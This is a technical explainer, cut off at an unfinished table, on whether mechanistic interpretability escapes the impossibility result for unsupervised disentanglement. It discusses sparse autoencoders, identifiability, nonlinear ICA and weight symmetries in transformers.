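# Recovering data-generating factors and recovering a network's internal variables: does interpretability escape the disentanglement impossibility result?

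## What are data-generating factors and a network's internal variables?

Disentangled representation learning and mechanistic interpretability are branches of machine-learning research that try to split complicated data into meaningful parts without labels. Disentanglement researchers look for the independent quantities behind a dataset, such as the colour and position of a pictured object. Interpretability researchers look inside a trained neural network for the quantities it computes on the way to an answer. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement is impossible from the data alone without further assumptions. Interpretability researchers use similar unsupervised methods, but they also have the network itself, including its weights. Does that access let them escape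 the impossibility result, or do many incompatible decompositions fit a network too?

### Two recovery problems

For the first problem, Locatello and colleagues assume that data is generated in two steps. A vector z is drawn at random from a distribution P(z), and then the observation x is drawn from P(x|z). The entries of z are the data-generating factors, the independent quantities assumed to have produced the data. If x is a picture, it may have thousands of pixels while z has a handful of entries. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the process to a renderer that takes the settings "car", "red" and a location and produces a photo of a red car. The learner gets many samples of x (the photos) but never sees z (the settings), and has to build a representation in which changing one factor changes one entry.

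Researchers can score an answer only when they already know z, so they test on artificial or carefully controlled images. Locatello and colleagues used seven such datasets. In four of them, x is an exact function of z. In the other three, x also depends on something random, such as a noisy background. Nobody has a list of the true factors for ordinary photographs or internet text.

The second problem starts from a trained network. The network turns an input x into an activation h, the vector of numbers it holds at one layer for that input, and its remaining layers turn h into an output. A researcher can run the network on any input, record h, and read all the weights. The goal is to recover the internal variables, which are quantities that the network computes and that its later layers use. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call finding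 these variables carving a network "at its joints". It is the first step of their reverse-engineering procedure, followed by describing what each part does and testing the description. Dividing the network into individual neurons would be convenient, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

Both problems involve the same chain, from z to x to h to the output. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use this chain to argue that the two targets may be close together. They rely on a theorem that a classifier's h is a linear function of z if the data have a certain clustered structure and training reaches the best possible solution. A linear mixture is much easier to undo than an arbitrary one. But the theorem requires h to have as many dimensions as there are factors, and Klindt and colleagues expect real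 networks to have far fewer. They also concede that the idea of a data-generating process is "somewhat controversial".

Even where h contains the factors, the later layers may not use them. For this reason, the Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* separates "features of the activations" from "features of the model". In one of its examples, a network takes in two numbers. Every pair in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. The curve will show up in the activations, and a method that studies only activations may well find it, but no step of the computation depends on it.

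A network can also compute with variables that a complete list of data-generating factors would leave out. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The natural factors behind each example are the two numbers to add, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which uses sines and cosines of those numbers. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

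### Superposition

A further difficulty is that a layer may hold more quantities than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a weighted sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where each w is a direction in the activation space and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature on the current input. When d exceeds the number of dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so a reading along one of them also picks up some of the others. Superposition is the name for this arrangement when the strengths remain readable despite the overlap. It works because most features are inactive on most inputs.

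Their smallest example stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 0 or 1. A value of 1 means the first feature is active, −1 means the second is, and 0 normally means neither is. The reading is wrong only when both are active and cancel, which happens on 0.25% of inputs if each is independently active on 5%. The usual score for such a reading is the fraction of variance unexplained, the average squared error divided by the variance of the quantity being reconstructed. Here it is about 5% for each feature. A purely linear reading leaves 50% unexplained however rare the features are, which is why the methods below include a nonlinear step.

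It is still uncertain how far large networks work like this. Klindt and colleagues gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both, and the first two representations added up to roughly the third. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically clear in the network's representations and absent in the raw pixels. This is decent evidence for addition, but it does not show that there are more features than dimensions, or that "elephant" is one of the units being added. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

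### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that squeezes h through a code with few active entries and then rebuilds it:

c = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dc + b′

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies h by a matrix E, adds an offset b, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU operation), which leaves the sparse code c. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of D in the proportions given by c, plus another offset. Each column of D is a direction, and a direction together with the rule for how strongly it is active on an input is one feature. The whole set is the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to minimise the average of

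‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ),

that is, reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, with λ setting the exchange rate between them.

The number of features n is the dictionary size, typically several times the dimension of h. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of features active at once, small, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum of feature strengths instead. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code; Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150. Transcoders, a close relative, predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activation.

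For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and the encoder uses the same directions with no offsets.

1. The activation is h = (2, 0.3).
2. Multiplying it by each direction gives 2, −0.74 and −1.26.
3. ReLU removes the negative values, so the code is c = (2, 0, 0).
4. The decoder returns twice the first direction, ĥ = (2, 0).
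5. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2, and the loss is 0.29.

The reconstruction points in almost the same direction as the original. Their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is 0.99 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The encoder is less accurate on other inputs. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, it finds the right pair but gives each a strength of 0.5. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero. As Shi and colleagues point out about this arrangement, no decoder can then tell whether all the features are active or none are.

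A researcher can also replace h with ĥ in the network and run the remaining layers. Researchers usually measure how much this changes the output probabilities with the KL divergence. This is the average of the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one, weighted by the original probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If the network originally gave two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and now gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 (in natural logarithms).

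The training loss above contains no such check, since it depends only on h. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives an example where this matters. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn blue, red, square and circle, with two active for each object, or it could learn one feature for each combination, with one active. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and have length 1, the feature activations for a blue square sum to 1 + 1 = 2 in the first dictionary and 1.41 in the second. Training therefore favours a "blue square" feature, although the network's own variables are blue and square.

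### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence and assumptions determine its value. Suppose a café bill lists one coffee and one cake for £7 in total. Coffee could cost £3 and cake £4, or coffee £5 and cake £2. The possible prices form an equivalence class, the set of answers that fit the available evidence equally well. A second bill, for two coffees and one cake, comes to £10. If the café kept its prices the same, coffee must cost £3 and cake £4. Listing the cake first or counting in pence changes how these prices are written, but not the prices themselves.

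Dictionaries have the same harmless ambiguities. Swapping two columns of D along with the matching entries of c leaves ĥ unchanged, so the order of the features means nothing. Doubling a column while halving its entry in the code also leaves ĥ unchanged. That freedom would let training cheat the activity penalty by making the columns long and the entries small, so, as Barez and colleagues explain, researchers usually fix every column at length 1. Some models leave the sign free as well. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, ask whether a model should record an object's horizontal position from left to right or from right to left, and there is no sensible answer. (An SAE with ReLU has less freedom here, because its entries cannot be negative.)

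Other ambiguities are harmful. A rotation of the coordinates can mix colour with position in every entry, so that no single entry gives the colour, even though no information is lost. Researchers therefore describe a representation as identifiable "up to" some class of changes, and a reader has to check how large that class is. Which changes count as harmless is partly a choice. Reizinger and colleagues treat red-green-blue and hue-saturation-brightness values as equivalent descriptions of a colour because they yield identical images, though converting one to the other takes more than reordering and rescaling.

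"Identifiable" also has two senses, which Nelson and colleagues separate. Statistical identifiability means that all runs of a training method that reach the best possible loss end with the same representation, up to the permitted changes and perhaps a small error. Structural identifiability means that the runs also agree with a ground truth. In the café example, two customers who have only the first bill, and who both assume that everything on the menu costs the same, will agree that coffee costs £3.50, which is wrong.

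For SAEs, agreement is much easier to check. A researcher can train the SAE twice from different seeds (the numbers that set the random starting point of a run), pair up the features and compare them, for instance by cosine similarity. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) adopts agreement between runs as its definition because nobody can test recovery of the true concepts without having them. It adds that if runs disagree badly, recovery of any single truth must be poor too. Agreement doesn't show that recovery is good, however, since every run could settle on the same "blue square" features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tries to make up for the missing truth by choosing specific tasks and comparing SAEs with dictionaries built from labelled concepts.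 This provides a reference point, but it depends on people having picked the right concepts.

The term "ground truth" is also ambiguous. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello note that interpretability researchers often use it to mean the "true" data-generating concepts. When the goal is to understand how a network works, the ground truth is the network's internal variables. A dictionary for the modular-addition network that recovered only the two input numbers would meet the first standard but fail the second, because it would miss the sines and cosines the network uses to compute the sum.

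## What does the impossibility result for unsupervised disentanglement prove?

In the café example, one bill fitted many pairs of prices. Locatello and colleagues proved that a dataset likewise fits many sets of factors, even if the learner has unlimited data and already knows how the factors are distributed.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 is about a vector z with at least two entries and a density that factorises, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), so that the entries are independent. For any such z there are infinitely many functions f, from the set of possible values of z to itself, with these properties:

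- f is a bijection, so f(z) contains all the information in z.
- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z: P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u.
- The derivative ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is nonzero for every i and j, almost everywhere. Changing any one factor slightly therefore changes every entry of f(z).

Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) "completely entangled". Their proof builds f in four steps.

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, P(zᵢ ≤ the observed value). This gives independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1.
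2. Apply the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function to each one. This gives independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

The other steps treat each coordinate separately, so all the mixing happens in step 3. Step 3 preserves the distribution because the joint density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, which A does not change. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and each gives a different f.

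Take two factors that are already standard Gaussians, so that only step 3 does anything. Let z₁ be an object's size and z₂ its brightness, both in standard deviations from the average. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. But an object of above-average size and average brightness, (1, 0), now has the coordinates (0.71, 0.71). If the object grows, both coordinates increase, and neither represents size or brightness alone.

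Converting the factors to Gaussians before rotating extends this to other distributions. Suppose both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, so their values fill a square. Rotating the square directly would push its corners out of the permitted range. The four steps instead take the point (0.84, 0.5) to roughly (1, 0), then to (0.71, 0.71), and finally to (0.76, 0.76), still inside the square. Applying the steps to every point leaves the square evenly filled.

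### What follows for a learner who sees only x

Let G be the process that turns size and brightness, z, into a picture, x = G(z). A second process could draw ẑ from the same distribution as z, rotate it by 45 degrees and then apply G. It would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A representation with one entry for size and one for brightness is disentangled with respect to the first process but entangled with respect to the second, and the pictures give no way to tell which process produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data.

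A method that returns size and brightness can still be right, because G may have started from size and brightness. The theorem only rules out a guarantee based on the distribution of x alone. To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference among answers that fit equally well, such as a preference for simpler decoders. The bias also has to suit the data. The customer who assumed that everything on the menu cost the same had a bias strong enough to pick out one set of prices, but it was the wrong set. This is why Locatello and colleagues say that inductive biases are necessary on both the models and the datasets.

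The theorem covers only independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it. The theorem also concerns arbitrary generating processes, while real ones may have structure that a learner can exploit.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

Existing methods already had inductive biases, which might have been good enough in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues ran every combination of six methods, six regularisation strengths, 50 seeds and seven datasets, 12,600 in total.

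All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder turns a picture into a Gaussian distribution over codes, and its decoder turns a code sampled from that distribution back into a picture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the KL divergence between the code distribution and a fixed prior, usually independent standard Gaussians. The variants add pressure towards independent code entries:

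- β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a number greater than 1.
- AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on how much information the code can carry and gradually loosens it.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, a measure of statistical dependence among the code entries.
- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity matrix.

Every model had the same architecture and ten code entries. Locatello and colleagues scored the results with six metrics. One of them, the Mutual Information Gap, is the difference in information between the two code entries that carry the most information about a factor. If size and brightness were each spread evenly over two entries, as in the rotated example, the gap would be zero.

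On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting and a good seed beat one with a good setting and a bad seed. The researchers had fixed the six strengths for each method in advance, so a different range might have helped some methods.

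Some runs scored well, but a user would have to identify them without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the other quantities available without labels showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues then tried choosing a method and regularization strength on a labelled dataset and using them on another dataset. The table shows how often, over 10,000 trials, a model chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly selected one.

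| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The 80.7% is of little use to someone without labels, since achieving it requires labels for the same dataset. On a new dataset, the transferred choice was only slightly better than chance, and it gave no way to tell a good seed from a bad one. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

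The penalties mostly had their intended effect. With stronger regularisation, the entries of codes sampled from the encoder became less correlated. However, researchers normally use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and the entries of the mean generally became more correlated. DIP-VAE-I, which constrains the mean directly, was the exception.

The theorem does not predict these numbers. Different seeds may have led to different members of one equivalence class, as the theorem allows, but some runs may have fitted the data worse. The experiment does show that the biases of six leading methods were unreliable even on small artificial datasets with a few known factors.

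### The older result in nonlinear ICA

The core of the theorem was decades old. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the problem of recovering independent sources from their mixtures. When the mixing is linear, x = As, the sources are identifiable up to order and scale as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), a review, explains this intuitively. A sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables are, so one can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian directions in the data.

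This stops working once the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. The review traces the problem to a construction that Darmois published in 1952, which works for any two observed variables, such as people's height and weight. We can replace each person's weight with a percentile, the fraction of people of the same height who weigh less. At every height this percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of height, and together the two numbers determine the original measurements. Height and the percentile are therefore a valid pair of "independent sources". So are weight and a percentile for height, and one could also start from body mass index or almost any other combination. Requiring the sources to be non-Gaussian doesn't help, because a nonlinear function can give each source any distribution.

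Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, also credit that paper with the trick of mapping to Gaussians, rotating and mapping back. The 2023 review calls the 2019 theorem "a slight variation" on Darmois. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and claim something narrower as new, an explicit construction in which every factor affects every entry.

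### Side information

Since the 1999 result, researchers have looked for extra evidence or assumptions that rule out the false solutions. One option is an auxiliary variable u, which the learner observes along with x and which changes the distribution of the factors. It could be a class label, a time segment or the country the data came from.

The example of the two Gaussians shows why this can help. Suppose u records whether it is day or night. By day, size and brightness both have variance 1, and the rotated pair is independent as before. By night, the variance of size rises to 4. The rotated variables now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6, so a learner who requires independence under both conditions can reject them. If instead only the average size changes at night, the rotated pair remains independent under both conditions, and the learner still cannot reject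 it.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general theorem along these lines. They assume x = f(z) + ε, where z has n entries and ε is independent noise. Given u, the factors are independent, and the density of each zᵢ is proportional to

Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp[Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(u)].

Here the T's are fixed functions of the factor and the λ's are coefficients that vary with u. For a Gaussian with changing mean and variance, k = 2 and the T's are z and z². The theorem has four conditions:

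1. The characteristic function of the noise (its Fourier transform) is nonzero almost everywhere.
2. f is injective, so different factors never give the same f(z).
3. The T's are differentiable almost everywhere, and those belonging to one factor are linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
4. There are nk + 1 values of u, written u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the nk vectors λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent.

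Now let a second model of this form, with f̃ and T̃, give the same distribution of x for every u. Then

T(f⁻¹(x)) = A T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + c

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector c. The models agree on the factors up to the functions T and one linear mixture. A second theorem removes the mixture when k is at least 2, the T's are twice differentiable and f has all its second-order cross-derivatives. Each recovered factor then corresponds to one true factor, up to order and a transformation of that factor alone.

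For two Gaussian factors with changing means and variances, condition 4 requires 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 values of u. Two values were enough in the day-and-night example because the only alternative to exclude was a known rotation, whereas the theorem has to exclude every nonlinear alternative. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that the linear mixture cannot be removed if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change.

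Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five factors and 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each. The average correlation between true and recovered factors was above 95%, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover them. But the formal guarantee requires infinite data, an infinitely flexible model and training that finds the global optimum, as *I Don't Need u* (2021) notes. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

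The order of the data can also serve as side information. If the sources are independent of one another across time, then s₁ at one moment must be independent of s₂ at any delay. Each delay gives the learner another constraint, which Darmois's construction does not have to satisfy because it assumes unrelated samples.

### Restrictions on the mixing

A learner with no side information can instead assume more about f, but it is easy to assume too much. The 2023 review proves that if the Jacobian of f (its matrix of partial derivatives) is orthogonal everywhere, f must be a linear map plus a constant, so there is no nonlinear mixing to undo. With two sources, the weaker assumption that f preserves angles leaves some ambiguity, since Hyvärinen and Pajunen could determine the sources only up to a rotation.

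Zheng and colleagues assume that the mixing is sparse, meaning that each observed variable depends on only some of the sources. For every source, some set of observed variables must have only that source in common. For example, let x₁ depend on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₁ and s₃, and x₃ on s₂ and s₃. Then x₁ and x₂ share only s₁, x₁ and x₃ share only s₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only s₃. The sources are then identifiable up to order and a transformation of each one, provided that f and its inverse are smooth, the learner looks for a solution with as few dependencies as possible, and a technical condition excludes degenerate cases. Rotating the sources would typically make each observed variable depend on more of them, so the search for few dependencies rules it out.

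Based partly on experiments with images, Zheng and colleagues think that many practical processes may meet these conditions. Raw pixels look like a difficult case, though, because a dependency counts if it occurs for even one value of the sources. If an object can appear anywhere in the picture, its colour counts as affecting every pixel. This sparsity also differs from that of a sparse autoencoder, where each feature is inactive on most inputs but may affect every entry of the activation when active.

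### Interventions on the factors

The learner may also have data from an experiment in which someone changed a factor. Suppose a photographer uses only objects of average size, so that z₁ = 0, and leaves brightness alone. The rotated variables become −z₂/√2 and z₂/√2, which are negatives of each other. If the learner knows that the photographer changed only one factor, it can rule out the rotated pair.

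Interventions are especially important in causal representation learning, which allows factors to influence one another instead of assuming they are independent. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes interventions and temporal data as the typical sources of variation in that field. The drawback is that researchers must manipulate the factors or find data in which they changed in a suitable way.

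### Where the theory stands in 2026

Recent work has weakened some of these requirements. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) keeps the different conditions of the auxiliary-variable approach but does not tell the learner which condition applies to each sample. It assumes that the factors follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning that it applies a different linear map plus a constant in each of several regions, as ReLU networks do.

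The main condition on the factors is that no linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, maps the mixture onto itself. A single round Gaussian violates this condition because every rotation maps it onto itself, but a mixture of two Gaussians generally satisfies it. The decoder's regions must also have sufficiently distinct boundaries in the data, and no two combinations of region and mixture component may produce the same Gaussian. Under these conditions, the distribution of x determines the decoder and the distribution of the factors up to one linear map and a shift. If the factors are independent within each component, only their order, scale and shift remain undetermined. Wu describes this as exchanging one set of assumptions for another. The result also assumes that the distribution of x is known perfectly, so it does not show how much data a learner would need.

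Practical methods lag behind the theory. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) reports that many identifiability results for causal representation learning do not assume particular families of distributions, but that achieving them with deep generative models has remained an open problem.

Another difficulty is that users can rarely check whether the assumptions hold. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore study what a learner can still recover without side information or a particular form of mixing. They assume a smooth, injective generating process and again have the learner prefer few dependencies between factors and observations. Under some further technical conditions, the learner can separate the factors that two groups of observed variables share from the factors that affect only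 one group. Suppose lighting and position affect a camera's readings, while position and loudness affect a microphone's. The learner can then separate position from the other two, and lighting from loudness. But if the object's colour also affected the camera's readings, it could remain mixed with lighting, because both affect only the camera.

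## What does access to the weights change?

The learner in the impossibility theorem has only samples of x, while an interpretability researcher has the whole network. This gives the researcher several advantages, some of which weaken the theorem's application to interpretability much more than others. In one respect, though, interpretability is harder than disentanglement.

### How the two problems differ

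A recorded activation h has no measurement error, and a researcher can collect as many as the computing budget allows. Neither property avoids the theorem, because Locatello and colleagues prove it for a learner with infinite data, and it holds even when x is an exact function of z. Here h corresponds to x, and the internal variables behind it to z. If a researcher knew only that some unknown function had mixed independent variables into h, the rotation argument would apply unchanged.

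Access to the weights reveals the function g that the later layers apply to h to produce the network's output. Nothing in the theorem corresponds to g, because in its setting the factors produce x and the process ends there. Knowing g provides a test for candidate variables that a collection of photographs does not. An internal variable is by definition a quantity that later layers use, so a candidate that can vary freely without affecting g(h) is not one.

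The researcher can also intervene by setting h to any value and running the remaining layers. In the photographer example, an intervention helped because the learner knew that only one factor had changed. Here, pushing h along a direction changes a single internal variable only if that direction already corresponds to one, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. The result is another value of g, which anyone with the weights could have calculated. Interventions still help because the researcher can compute g at activations that no input in the data produces. If every red object in the data is a square, colour and shape always vary together in the recorded activations, but the researcher can vary them separately and see how the output responds.

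With access to the weights, researchers also know exactly what process they are trying to explain, whereas photographs alone do not show which process generated them. Two researchers who disagree about a network's internal variables will still agree on every multiplication between h and the output. They disagree about how to divide a fully known calculation into parts, and further measurements of the network might not settle that.

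The disadvantage is that nobody has a list of a language model's internal variables to check results against. Locatello and colleagues used datasets with known factors, which is how they discovered that the methods they tested were unreliable. In the comments on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader suggests that steering with a feature, or removing it, is enough to tell whether the model uses it. Another asks how this would distinguish a true feature from one that points in almost the same direction. People have fully reverse-engineered some small networks, such as one for modular addition, but testing methods on these is only a partial substitute, because large models may work differently.

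### The same function in other coordinates

Even complete knowledge of g leaves a large ambiguity. For any invertible R,

g(h) = (g ∘ R⁻¹)(Rh).

The right-hand side converts h to new coordinates, converts it back and applies g. Suppose h has two entries and the next layer computes 3h₁ + h₂. With p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂, the same quantity is 2p + q. Someone who knows g in one coordinate system can work it out in any other, so g alone gives no reason to treat h₁ and h₂ as the variables instead of p and q. Unlike the alternatives in the theorem, which had to preserve the distribution of the factors, R doesn't have to preserve anything.

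One can build this ambiguity into a transformer's weights. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Suppose a block computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where x is now the residual stream and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Let Q be a rotation with inverse Qᵀ, and replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out.

1. The stream now holds Qx instead of x.
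2. The neurons receive W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, exactly as before.
3. The block adds QF(x), so the stream becomes Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)).

The whole stream has rotated, but the neurons' values and the final output are unchanged. *ARO* (2026) notes that this works only if the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix. The normalisation between layers must also allow it. RMSNorm does, because it divides the stream by its root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out one direction, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite LayerNorm networks with RMSNorm.

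The original and rotated networks give the same output for every input, but the first entry of the stream differs between them, so it would be odd to call that entry one of the network's variables. However, if a neuron has input weights w and the stream is x, the neuron's input w·x is the same in both networks, because w rotates along with x. The weights can therefore identify specific quantities even where they don't determine the axes.

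### Axes that a nonlinearity picks out

A matrix can undo a rotation that comes before it, but not if there is a ReLU in between. For example, ReLU turns h = (0, −1) into (0, 0). If we first rotate h by 45 degrees, we get (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Every matrix maps (0, 0) to (0, 0), so no later matrix can turn the first result into the second.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) identifies which linear changes of coordinates can pass through a ReLU. These are the invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies ReLU(Ah) = B ReLU(h) for every h. Such an A can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each one by a positive number.

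1. If h has no positive entries, ReLU(h) is zero. ReLU(Ah) must then be zero as well, so Ah has no positive entries either.
2. Let h be −1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Then Ah is minus one column of A, so that column has no negative entries.
3. The inverse of A also has a partner, the inverse of B, so it has no negative entries either.
4. A matrix and its inverse can both be free of negative entries only if each row and column of the matrix has exactly one nonzero entry, which must be positive.

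A dictionary has these ambiguities anyway. Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning its individual neurons are special axes. The table combines results from Godfrey and colleagues with those in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025). GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU.

| Part of a transformer | Changes of coordinates that can leave the output the same |
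|---|---|
| Neurons with GELU | Reordering |
| Neurons with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation or reflection |
| Queries and keys in an attention head | Any invertible linear map, if the two sets of weights compensate |

An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to select which earlier words to draw on. The individual entries of these vectors have no fixed meaning, but the product of the query and key weight matrices does, because it determines the comparison.

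Godfrey and colleagues checked the ReLU result on a small image classifier. They transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. They also counted how many units in image networks matched concepts that people recognise. Rotating the axes reduced this count in a standard ResNet-50, which has a ReLU at the layer they examined, but not in two networks without an activation function there. This suggests that the nonlinearity made neurons easier to interpret.

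A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) connects the privileged axes to later computation. If two ReLU networks have linearly related values just before the nonlinearity in two successive layers, then every "used" neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other, up to scale. A neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero somewhere in the data and its outgoing weights are not all zero. Each used ReLU puts a bend in the function where the neuron switches on, and a linear map can't remove that bend. Real networks satisfy the assumption only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows errors. The result covers a transformer's neurons and, in a modified form, its attention heads, but not the residual stream.

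Training may still give the residual stream preferred axes, even though the function does not depend on them. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared one small language model with others, using 627 sentences. They used some of the sentences to match each unit in one model's stream with the most similar unit in the other's, then measured the correlation on the rest. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs. The difference was close to zero before training and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suspect that the cause is the Adam optimiser, which scales the update to each weight separately. The best rotation they could find gave much higher correlations than the original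 axes, so reading the stream one entry at a time would be a poor way to decompose it.

Later weights can also narrow the choice when some directions have no effect on later layers. In the example with 3h₁ + h₂, moving h along (1, −3) does not change the sum, because 3 × 1 − 3 = 0. If the later layers receive only this sum, it is the only quantity they can use, whatever coordinates we write it in. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) applies this idea by computing the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to h, rotating the activations to line up with the main gradient directions, and dropping directions whose gradients are close to zero.

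But if later layers read as many independent directions as h has dimensions, no direction can be dropped. The Local Interaction Basis therefore also looks for coordinates with few interactions between neighbouring layers. This preference is an inductive bias, though it may be a reasonable one. Researchers can use the weights to work out how complicated g is in each coordinate system, but they are assuming that the simplest one is right.

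### Features of the activations and features of the model

Many dictionary methods use none of this information. *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which decompose each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. The post suggests defining features of the activations as those that describe the activations in the fewest bits, and features of the model as those that make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with few connections between features in different layers. A dictionary that does well by one of these criteria may do badly by the other.

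Suppose a layer's activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 features might represent the curve as 500 short segments, with only a few features active at a time. The network itself might use 100 directions, which divide the curve coarsely except where small differences affect the output. Few of the SAE's features would match those directions. The Apollo researchers found segments like these when they trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, where the curve represents a word's position in the text. They also report that the features an SAE finds depend heavily on its training data. That is worrying if the aim is to find the network's own variables, which presumably do not change with the researcher's choice of text.

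In the post's example of red and blue squares and circles, sparsity favours the composed dictionary ("blue square" and so on), with an L0 of 1, over the product dictionary (blue, red, square, circle), with an L0 of 2. According to the post, adjusting the sparsity penalty probably wouldn't change this. Two networks could have identical activations at this layer but different next layers. Network A's next layer could have one neuron each for blue, red, square and circle, while network B's has one for each of the four objects.

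| | Composed dictionary | Product dictionary |
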